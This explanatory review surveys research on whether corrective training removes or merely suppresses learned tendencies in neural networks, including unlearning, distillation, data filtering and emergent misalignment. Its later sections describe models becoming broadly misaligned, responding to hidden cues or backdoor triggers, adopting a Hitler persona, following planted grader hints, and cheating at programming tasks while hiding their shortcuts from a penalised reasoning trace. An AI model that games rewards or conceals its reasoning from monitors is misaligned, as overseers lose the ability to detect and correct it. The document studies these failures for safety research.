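A text in this language starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, then each of those is replaced with a pair, and after four rounds the text is 16 symbols long. The main experiment has 24 symbols at each stage, and each can be replaced by any of six pairs, which work like synonyms. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work backward from a text to the symbols behind it. The rules allow about 11 trillion texts, far too many for a network to memorize.

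Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million weights to predict the next symbol. They deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the network on texts that used only the other three. To measure its output, they had the network write texts and counted how often these used a deleted pair. To measure its representations, they replaced one pair in a text with a deleted pair for the same symbol, and measured the overlap between the network's internal activity before and after the swap. An overlap near 1 means the network still encodes the two pairs as the same symbol.

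The share of deleted rules in the output quickly fell from one half to near zero, but the overlap stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps before falling. The network also kept using its representation of the deleted rules. When a text began with them, it could still predict a continuation that followed the remaining rules, and this ability declined at about the same time as the overlap.

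Suppressing a rule was also much easier than learning it. The rules for earlier rounds take longer to learn because they link symbols that are further apart in the text. Each additional level took about six times as long to learn, but only about 1.7 times as long to suppress during fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning can reuse representations that the original training had to build, although their theory fully explains the timing only for the lowest level.

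### A steady push and a random walk

The two kinds of forgetting depended differently on the step size η, also called the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, which moves each weight by roughly η per step, however large or small the gradient is. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about η·t in t steps. If its direction is random from step to step, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about η·√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance d is therefore

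steady gradient: t ≈ d/η

random gradient: t ≈ (d/η)²

Suppose a weight has to move by 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.0001, this takes 100 steps if the gradient is steady and 10,000 if it is random. With a learning rate of 0.00003, it takes about 330 steps and 110,000 steps, respectively.

Luo and colleagues compared three learning rates. The time until the network stopped writing deleted rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until it lost its representations of those rules was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. This suggests that a steady gradient stopped the behavior, while accumulated noise from the random choice of training texts eroded the representations.

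Another possible explanation was that training slowly damages the representations by continuing to make the deleted rules less likely after they have almost disappeared from the output. To test this, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong symbol that was already about 3,000 times less likely than the network's top choice. The use of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before. The noise alone was enough to cause the decay, much as random mutations are enough to break a gene that an organism no longer uses.

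More training can therefore turn suppression into removal, because noise gradually degrades any computation that the training data does not exercise, including useful ones. This can happen even if the penalty never reaches the circuit. Noise should do much less damage to computations that the data does exercise, because training would repair them, as it did for the shared circuit in the earlier worked example. Developers who mix general text into fine-tuning to protect a model's other abilities will probably also protect the parts of a tendency that those abilities share.

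### Speeding up the drift or preventing it

*Weight decay*, the common practice of shrinking every weight slightly at each step, can speed up the removal. With a learning rate of η and a decay strength of λ, it brings unused weights close to zero over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0001 and a typical λ of 0.1. When decay needed less time than the noise to erase the representations of the deleted rules, they disappeared at the rate set by the decay. When it needed more, decay made little difference.

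Luo and colleagues got the opposite effect by moving every weight a small fraction of the way back toward its value before fine-tuning at each training step. A weak pull delayed the loss of the representations and a strong one prevented it for the whole run, but the network stopped using the deleted rules just as quickly in either case. The behavior could change with only a small movement of the weights. A developer who keeps a model close to its old weights to preserve its abilities may therefore also preserve what the training was meant to remove.

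The researchers checked whether the slow loss made the rules harder to relearn. They resumed training on the full set of rules from different points in the fine-tuning and counted the steps until the network used deleted rules 45% of the time, close to the original 50%. When retraining started after the behavior had stopped but before the representations decayed, the network relearned the rules at the three higher levels much faster than an untrained network learned them. When it started from the latest point, the network relearned only the top-level rules faster than an untrained network did, and took longer on the rules at the other levels.

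This comparison comes from a single run, and relearning had begun to slow before the representations decayed. Further fine-tuning had made the deleted rules less and less likely, so the network needed more steps to undo the suppression. Slower relearning can therefore mean stronger suppression rather than loss of the underlying computation.

### From an artificial language to French

Luo and colleagues found a similar sequence in a network with 34 million weights, trained first on mixed English and French text and then on English alone. The network stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representation of French sentences began to deteriorate only after about that point. They measured the deterioration by shuffling the words of a sentence and checking how much the network's activity changed, since a network that can no longer process French should respond similarly to real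 and shuffled sentences.

After 100 steps of fine-tuning on English, the network recovered its French almost immediately when the researchers reintroduced French. After 1,000 steps, relearning took almost as long as in a control network that had only ever learned English. By this test, fine-tuning removed most of the French in 1% as many steps as the original training took. The results were similar when the network kept French and lost English, and when Turkish replaced French.

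However, knowing a whole language is a capability rather than a tendency, and the network never saw French during the fine-tuning. The experiment closest to testing a tendency used two code-writing models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Fine-tuning taught them to indent with four spaces instead of tabs, or to format text one way instead of others. Luo and colleagues report a similar gap between behavior and representation only in limited cases.

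All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a network learns to reproduce examples. Developers often correct tendencies with reinforcement learning, which may cause less drift. In the comparison with evolution strategies, the reinforcement learning method GRPO left most weights almost unchanged. If that is typical, a tendency suppressed by reinforcement learning could remain in a model much longer than these experiments suggest.

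### Moving the weights further

If small changes to the weights are enough to stop a behavior, forcing larger changes might remove it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues tested this in small image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They made the classifiers forget up to 500 unusual pictures, such as atypical airplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognize a typical airplane without having trained on that picture. A control network that had never trained on the unusual airplanes labeled about half of them correctly.

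After several standard unlearning methods, the classifiers got about half of the forgotten pictures right, as did the control. The researchers then retrained the classifiers on only the other pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the control stayed at about 50%.

The networks that resisted this recovery were generally those whose weights had moved furthest from the original. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the damage by training on the retained pictures. They compared this with ordinary training on the same pictures using weight decay.

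| Unlearning method | Passes through the retained pictures | Forgotten pictures, after unlearning | Forgotten pictures, after retraining | Test accuracy, after unlearning | Test accuracy, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Weight decay | 30 | 78% | 94% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| Weight decay | 100 | 42% | 66% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Noise | 1 | 44% | 61% | 84.5% | 90.1% |
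| Noise | 100 | 46% | 59% | 86.0% | 89.6% |

Weight decay gradually removed the influence of the forgotten pictures, as the artificial-language results suggested it would, but it needed a third as many passes as the original training. Adding noise achieved more in a single pass. Neither method reduced recovery to the control's 50%, and adding noise lowered accuracy on new pictures by several points. The retraining also lasted only ten passes. A related method, which directly rewarded distance from the old weights, resisted recovery in the main experiments but failed in a larger classifier with the same settings.

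The distance a network's weights move can be misleading, because wrecking the network also moves them a long way. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, examined 30 unlearned language models and measured how much of the forgotten material came back after retraining on both forgotten and retained text. Recovery was only weakly related to the distance the weights had moved (rank correlation −0.36). It was much more strongly related (−0.78) to a score for *which* weights had moved, which is high when the changes fall mainly on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text.

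They explain this by noting that the gradient on a weight is proportional to the activity of the unit that feeds into it. If that unit is inactive on the retraining text, the gradient is zero and retraining cannot reverse the change. For the same reason, a suppressor that is active only on the forgotten material would also survive retraining on other text, so this test cannot rule out that the original circuit is still intact. Retraining on some of the forgotten material, as Chen and colleagues also did, is therefore a stronger test.

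They used the same principle to delete weights directly. In a model with 14 billion weights, accuracy on questions about dangerous cybersecurity knowledge fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and it did not recover after retraining on retained text. But accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge also fell, from 78.8% to 66.8%, which most developers would consider a large loss.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh network

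Developers can distill the corrected model into a new network instead of trying to find and delete the leftover computation. In the small logical networks described earlier, distillation left no recoverable clause. The new network learns from the corrected model's outputs, so nothing trains it to reproduce a circuit that doesn't affect them.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, isolated the effect of starting from random weights. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's probabilities on both languages, until the remaining difference was close to zero. They trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the control in the same way.

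All three models now behaved almost identically, even on Korean text. When the researchers trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two. The model that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the control. The result was similar in a second experiment, where the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

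This is strong evidence against using a model's outputs to judge whether training has removed a tendency. The bilingual model was trained toward an ideal target that no developer would have in practice, and it matched that target almost perfectly, yet much of its Korean remained in its weights.

Real developers would have to train the fresh network to imitate an imperfectly corrected model instead of a control. Distillation from such a model still made relearning much slower, and in some cases almost as slow as in the control. It worked less well when the corrected model still showed some of the unwanted ability. In the arithmetic experiment, distilling a model that still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly gave weaker protection than distilling one that answered 1.3%. A fresh network can learn anything that its teacher's outputs reveal, so distillation should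 remove a tendency that doesn't appear in those outputs more reliably than one that occasionally does.

Training a fresh network is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee, Foote and colleagues only partly erased the corrected model before having it imitate its former self. They set its weights to

new weights = (1 − α) · corrected weights + α · β · random noise

where α sets how much of the old network to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. Relearning became slower as α increased, but the model also needed more training to recover its useful abilities. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a network trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, at 60–80% of the cost. The researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data as unwanted or wanted, whereas filtering would have required them to label all of it.

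The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, an existing language model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed the relearning of dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge, but scores on general knowledge fell by about 5% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

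### Leaving the data out from the start

A developer can avoid the problem by never teaching a model the unwanted material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8–9% of documents. A less strict version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

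They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid the added safeguards. Still, the 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and training on them took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt contained the relevant information.

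Filtering prevents a model from learning something but doesn't remove it from an existing model, so a developer who discovers a problem later must repeat the whole training run. But a model trained on filtered data can serve as the control network that most studies of language models lack. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal activity on the unwanted topic, needed 50. By the savings formula, the RMU model had kept about 86% of its head start over the filtered one.

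That figure depends on how thorough the filtering was. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a model with 1.8 billion weights needed 1.5 times fewer tokens (33% fewer) to relearn after RMU than a model whose training data had been filtered by document, but 13 times fewer (92% fewer) than one whose data had been filtered word by word. If the filter misses some of the unwanted material and the control model learns it, unlearning looks more complete than it is.

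A network can also be slower to learn something than a control that never learned it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data, but also took one step of gradient ascent on some of them after every 50 ordinary steps to push the model away from medicine. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with only 0.10 million after filtering alone. Adding gradient ascent made little difference to performance on general text, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions.

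The savings here are about −19, so this model easily passes the test for removal. But training pushed it further from medical knowledge than a network that merely lacks that knowledge, and a later change to the weights might undo that push.

Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect the reason is that a model needs precise facts, found in only a few documents, to describe a dangerous procedure, whereas it can be toxic without any precise knowledge. If so, a model could quickly acquire some tendencies it had never had, and removing such a tendency completely would give little protection against later training that encourages it.

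### What a retrained network would have learned instead

Even a method that deletes every trace of something may not produce the network that would have existed without it. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, show why with a small network that has two ways to predict a label. One is a shortcut that works on all the data. The other is a more complicated cue, which is right in most of the data but points the wrong way in a small fraction ε. In that fraction the cue is also stronger, so that its average contributions cancel:

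(1 − ε) · ε − ε · (1 − ε) = 0

A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A network retrained from scratch without the small fraction of the data has nothing to cancel the complicated cue, so it relies on that cue almost entirely. To match the retrained network, an unlearning method must therefore teach the original network to use the complicated cue, which it never learned.

Standard methods had trouble removing the shortcut. Dolgova and colleagues proved that giving the deleted examples random labels leaves the shortcut (1 − ε)/(2ε) times as strong as the complicated cue, even with further training on the remaining data. If ε is 1%, the shortcut is about 50 times as strong, while in the retrained network the ratio falls toward zero. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the right balance between the two cues, but under some conditions it takes almost as long as training from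 scratch.

Something similar could happen with a tendency. Suppose a model learned to earn good ratings by agreeing with its users. A control model that never learned this shortcut might have learned to check what users said instead. Training away the first model's agreement would not by itself teach it to check, so it could end up no closer to flattery than the control but still be a worse assistant.

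In image classifiers, none of the eight unlearning methods that the researchers tested produced features close to those of a retrained network. Some methods left the original features mostly in place. Others changed them a lot without bringing them closer to the retrained network's, which is further evidence that distance from the original is a poor measure of success. Many of these classifiers had done well on standard tests of unlearning.

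The differences appeared when Dolgova and colleagues kept each classifier's features fixed and trained a new output layer to recognize 102 kinds of flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy, while the unlearned ones scored between 75.5% and 89.7%. Unlearned networks that were missing more of the retrained network's features generally did worse. The method that scored 89.7% had barely changed the original features, so its network kept most of their usefulness but also much of what it was supposed to forget. For one of the weaker methods, adding the missing features back recovered most of the lost accuracy, but adding random features did not.

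## Does corrective training remove a misaligned tendency or confine it to certain situations?

Unlike a fact or a language, a tendency may appear in some situations and not in others, so corrective training could weaken it everywhere or only in situations like those in the corrective examples. To find out which happens, researchers test remedies on *model organisms*, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw.

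Many of these models have *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The trained model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

### Mixing good examples with bad ones

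One possible remedy is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of the insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They asked each model eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had another language model judge the answers. They then repeated the questions with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples.

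| Model | Insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o would have passed the standard test even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. The format alone does not explain the bad answers, since GPT-4o without the extra training gave none when asked for the same format. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*, misbehavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training data. The narrow cue triggers misbehavior as broad as in the original experiment, with harmful advice, extreme opinions and lies on subjects unrelated to code.

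Diluting the insecure code in the training data only slightly reduced the misbehavior cued by the code-like format. When the share of insecure code fell from 90% to 20%, GPT-4o's rate of misbehavior in that format fell by less than three percentage points. On a few questions, the rate was higher at an intermediate share than at a larger one.

The cue for misaligned answers can also be a topic. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. A fifth were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so that test would not have revealed the problem either.

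### Correcting the model afterward

Developers often discover a problem only after the bad training is over. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like format, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the format, and most of them were to two of the eight questions.

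The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question in each of three training runs, so if every answer counted, 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400. The corrective conversations contained no code-like cues, yet they greatly reduced misbehavior in response to those cues. The correction therefore spread well beyond the situations it covered, as we would expect if it had removed the tendency.

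The order of the data seems to matter more than the proportions. When training on the roughly 6,000 insecure-code examples was followed by training on 10,000 good conversations, more than a third of all the examples were bad. The good data was still far more effective in that order than in a mixture where only a fifth of the examples were bad, which left a cued rate of 22.3%.

### Why a cue can survive the correction

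A model with two adjustable numbers can reproduce this pattern. Let the probability of misbehavior be

p = sigmoid(u + c·k)

where k is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it does not. The number u is the general tendency to misbehave, and c is the extra tendency in the presence of the cue. For a good example, with the loss −log(1 − p), the gradients are

∂L/∂u = p

∂L/∂c = p·k

Suppose u starts at −5 and c at 0, so the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time with or without the cue. Every bad example contains the cue, so it raises u and c equally. If both rise by 4, the model misbehaves 95% of the time with the cue and 27% without it. The good examples do not contain the cue, so k is 0 and they lower only u. Once u reaches −7, the rates are 4.7% with the cue and 0.09% without it.

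Both rates have fallen a lot, but the odds of misbehavior are still e⁴, or about 55, times as high with the cue as without it. More of the same training would lower both rates further without changing this ratio. To change it, developers would need good examples that contain the cue, which they can write only if they know what the cue is.

Mixing the data has a worse effect in this model. The good examples push u down while the bad ones keep pushing u + c up, so c has to grow, and the network learns to tell the two situations apart.

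The figures for GPT-4o roughly fit. According to Dubiński and colleagues, training on insecure code alone led to misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompt suggested coding, so the odds of a misaligned answer were about 7 times as high with the cue. After further training on 10,000 good conversations, the odds were about 10 times as high with the cue. After training on the mixture with 20% insecure code, they were at least 70 times as high. The first two ratios may be close by luck, since the two experiments used different cues and the second ratio depends on very few misaligned answers.

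A real network has no separate number for each cue, and good examples in one situation can affect behavior in others. But the simplified example shows how corrective training can work as intended and still leave the conditional part of a tendency unchanged.

### Telling the model that the bad behavior is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to prevent misbehavior from spreading, instead of correcting it later. During training, developers add an instruction that explains the bad behavior, such as a statement that cheating is allowed in this exercise. This should make the model less likely to become a bad assistant in general. They leave the instruction out after training.

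Adding an instruction during training to prevent a behavior can turn that instruction into a cue for the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset in which 90 answers to personal questions matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Those questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, which the 3,000 harmless examples lacked. With that formatting, GPT-4.1 trained on this data called itself Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the added prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%, much higher than when the prompt wasn't used in training.

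Other prompts also brought the persona back, including one that told the model never to adopt unexpected characters. Developers searching for hidden cues would be unlikely to test an instruction to behave well. But some of the trained models never adopted the persona in response to a given prompt, while others did so most of the time. When a different inoculation prompt was used in training, the cues that brought the persona back were much closer to that prompt's wording.

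Conditional misalignment was weaker when the training resembled the way companies train their best models. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was present, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned if another model had written the false answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the second case, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer had any effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the rate, from 18.4% to 3.1% in another model.

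### Confinement in more realistic training

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic observed something similar in a setting closer to commercial practice. Their models learned to cheat at programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned more broadly. The researchers then gave them ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, which resembled the training, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks.

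It is less clear how often cheating leads to broad misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with publicly available models and training tools. The models consistently learned to cheat but became severely misaligned only in some tests.

In the earlier paper *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to behave maliciously when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Under some conditions, the behavior persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts chosen to provoke it. In the newer experiments, the models acquired triggers that nobody had planned.

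A penalty can also leave a behavior in place while making it harder to see. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

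If the features of the solutions reflect how many shortcuts the model took, then unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the reward process, the model kept discussing its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen the tendency decline steeply.

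The attempt to reproduce Anthropic's experiment produced the same result in a different way. When training included a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The penalty did not specifically target the reasoning, but the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so reasoning that sounded honest probably incurred a smaller penalty.

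### Training away an implanted objective

A 2026 technical report compared how well five training methods correct a misaligned tendency in three language models with 3 to 20 billion weights. The researchers first trained each model to answer multiple-choice questions by following a hint planted in the prompt instead of working out the answer. Depending on the version, the hint was code that revealed which answer the grader would accept, a data tag that contained an answer, or the opinion of an invented authority. After this training, the models followed the hint 98.5–100% of the time and almost never mentioned it.

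Supervised fine-tuning on similar questions with correct answers was by far the most reliable remedy. It lowered the rate by 63 to 95 percentage points, with an average of 83. DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lowered it by 4 points or less in eight of nine cases. The reinforcement learning methods GRPO and PPO lowered it by 0 to 98 points. In one model, GRPO reduced use of the grader's code by 82 and 77 points in two runs, but not at all in a third run that differed only in its random seed. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, also gave mixed results.

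Reinforcement learning failed here because the bad behavior was too consistent. When every answer in a GRPO group earns the same reward, the weights do not change. If a model follows the planted answer 98.5% of the time on every question, all eight answers in a group of eight will be bad about 89% of the time. At 70%, this happens only about 6% of the time. In the earlier examples, by contrast, the gradient faded because the behavior had become too rare.

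DPO failed because its loss can become very small while the behavior hardly changes. For a good answer with probability g and a bad one with probability b, which started at g₀ and b₀, the loss is

L = −log sigmoid(β · [log(g/g₀) − log(b/b₀)])

where β sets how strongly the method responds to changes. Suppose β is 0.5 and the good answer starts with a probability of 1 in 100 million. If training raises this to 1 in 1,000, the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.003, and there is almost nothing left to learn. The model still gives the bad answer 99.9% of the time.

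The report concludes that supervised fine-tuning erased the implanted objectives, because the repaired models followed the planted answers 26–34% of the time, compared with 33–44% for models that never had the implant. But this comparison measures only outputs, and a suppressed tendency could produce the same result. In the earlier experiment, a bilingual model imitated an English-only one almost perfectly and still relearned Korean much faster.

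Cleanup was also easier than it would be in practice. The corrective questions came from the same collection as those that created the objective and contained the same planted cues, but with correct answers. In the two-number example, this corresponds to good examples with k equal to 1, which lower both c and u. A company that had not identified the cause of a problem could not write such examples. The report describes this as perhaps its most important limitation.

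The advantage of supervised fine-tuning may still carry over to larger models. In an informal study, Google DeepMind researchers traced most of the safety-related properties of Gemini models to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with little contribution from reinforcement learning.

### Does harmless training bring the objective back?

The technical report then describes training the repaired models on new questions without trying to revive the implanted objective. This harmless training rarely brought the objective back. After supervised repair, more supervised training reduced the average rate on unseen questions from 47% to 33%, while DPO raised it slightly, from 47% to 52%.

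However, this test was not sensitive to suppression. In models that DPO had failed to repair, the same supervised training reduced the rate from 89% to 36%. The training evidently acted as a second repair, since it again taught the models correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Training that weakens even a fully active objective is unlikely to reveal one that an earlier repair had only suppressed.

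The largest relapse occurred in the model with 20 billion weights. DPO had reduced the model's use of the planted data tag from 99% to 31%, the method's only substantial success. A second round of DPO, on harmless data, raised the rate back to 90.5%.

The same model had followed the tag 88.5% of the time before the objective was implanted. The implant added only about 10 percentage points, and the relapse took the model back to about its original rate. The relapse looks like the return of the implanted objective, but it may have been the return of an older habit of trusting answers in the prompt. DPO had suppressed that habit in this one case, and the next round of training undid the suppression.

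### Why a second study calls the same remedy shallow

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues reach a much less favorable conclusion about supervised fine-tuning, finding that the suppression it produces is often shallow and easy to reverse. They also trained a model with 20 billion weights to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions, and trained a copy of the same model on insecure code, which produced emergent misalignment.

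He et al. and the technical report disagree mostly because only He et al. retrained a repaired model on the bad data. In their insecure-code experiment, supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of safe answers reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.62%. Training the repaired model on insecure code again raised the rate to 9.62% after 500 examples and 17.38% after 6,000.

The two studies found similar things when the later training was harmless. He and colleagues took the model that had been trained to follow wrong hints and then repaired with supervised training, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of reasoning on unrelated problems. This raised the rate at which a hint turned a right answer into a wrong one from 6.0% to 11.5%. In a smaller model, the rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%. The larger model's rate was 26.1% before the bad training, so it was still much less likely to follow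 a wrong hint than it had been originally.

The corrective training also differed. The model trained on insecure code misbehaved in many kinds of conversation and had no obvious trigger, so He and colleagues had to use general safety examples. The corrections in the technical report could target the planted cue.

The relapse on insecure code does not by itself show that the tendency was only suppressed, because the same data had also misaligned a model that was not misaligned before, at a rate of 29.5%. The repaired model reached only 17.38% after 6,000 examples, so there is no sign that it relearned the misalignment faster, although the original training may have repeated the data more times. The rise to 9.62% after 500 examples is more suggestive, and would be evidence of suppression if a model that had never been misaligned stayed well below that level after the same 500 examples.

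Reinforcement learning worked better here than in the technical report, at least in the larger model, where GRPO reduced the use of wrong hints from 70.3% to 6.3%. The implanted behavior was less consistent than in the other study, so most groups of answers probably contained both good and bad ones for GRPO to compare. In the smaller model, GRPO failed unless a short round of supervised fine-tuning came first.

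### A repair that is harder to undo than the original model

He and colleagues suspected that ordinary corrective training teaches a model to start its answers well but not to recover from a bad start. Their method, PEARL, saves bad answers from the misaligned model and cuts them off at random points. During reinforcement learning, the model has to continue some of these partial answers and is rewarded for turning them into good ones. It also trains on ordinary prompts.

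After PEARL, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers, even after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. The same retraining raised the rate to 3.22% in the model corrected with GRPO. PEARL's advantage was smaller on the wrong-hint task, where training on harmless data raised the larger model's rate from 1.7% to 3.8%. On the same task, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL in the smaller model after enough retraining on bad data.

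This durability is valuable, but it is not evidence that PEARL removed the tendency. A healthy model becomes misaligned after training on insecure code, so a repaired model that had only lost the tendency should too. PEARL must have added something that resists the bad training. It resembles the method that pushed a model away from medical knowledge until it needed far more medical text to learn the subject than a model that had never seen any.

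The eight standard questions that He and colleagues used to measure misalignment may also have missed some misbehavior, because they contain no code-like cues. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, models trained on a mixture of good conversations and insecure code did well on these questions but badly when the prompt called for a code-like format. A model trained on safe answers first and insecure code afterward might also misbehave only when coding.

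### When durability comes from the length of the answers

Other evidence for lasting repair turned out to depend on an unintended difference in the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The two datasets contained safe and risky answers to the same 6,000 questions. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the brief safe training seemed to have made the model immune.

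However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to about the same length, they could then make the repaired model misaligned again. They saw a similar pattern with medical advice. Length may have mattered because longer answers contain more text to learn from, so the good phase trained the model more than the bad phase did.

They conclude that emergent misalignment and its repair are both more fragile than earlier work suggests. The result best supports caution about claims that a repair is durable. It does not show that the original misalignment was an artifact, since the risky advice still produced it after they matched the lengths. It also leaves open whether the repair removed the tendency, because a healthy model becomes misaligned on the same risky advice. Answering that question would require comparing how quickly the repaired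 and healthy models become misaligned.

### A persona that exists before the bad training

A well-behaved model may become misaligned quickly because it already contains much of what misaligned behavior requires. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for a misaligned *persona*, a representation of a certain kind of speaker, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had received only ordinary pretraining and instruction training.

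Nadaf had the model read each answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt describing the speaker as careful and cautious. The words of the answer were identical, so any difference in the model's activity while reading them had to come from its representation of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the words of each answer. Then, for each of four subjects, including coding, Nadaf found the four directions that best captured these averages across all the answers. The directions for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. The model therefore represented a reckless speaker in a similar way whatever the subject.

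Nadaf then tested whether these directions play a part in emergent misalignment:

- Training on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the model's activity throughout that training, none were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%.
- Adding the persona directions to the activity of the untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, although it had given no misaligned answers without them. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no effect.

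The first result is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the bad advice itself. Removing the directions may have left it unable to represent a bad adviser at all, and then misalignment would have had nothing to spread from. Nadaf did not test whether the model could still play a bad adviser on request.

Removing the directions after the bad training was much less effective. It reduced misaligned answers by only about 36%, so either the trained model had other ways to produce them or the late removal was weaker. Changing the weights permanently did not work either. Nadaf edited them so that some layers could no longer write to the persona directions, then measured how strongly the persona had to be added back before the model began to favor misaligned answers. The edited model needed no stronger an addition than the unedited one. About 97% of the persona's representation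 had also re-formed in the space the edit was supposed to clear.

By this measure, the edit at most suppressed the tendency. Jain and colleagues had similarly found an ability surviving under a wrapper, but they had trained that ability into the model themselves. Nadaf used the same method to locate the persona in the weights for all three edits, so a better method might still succeed.

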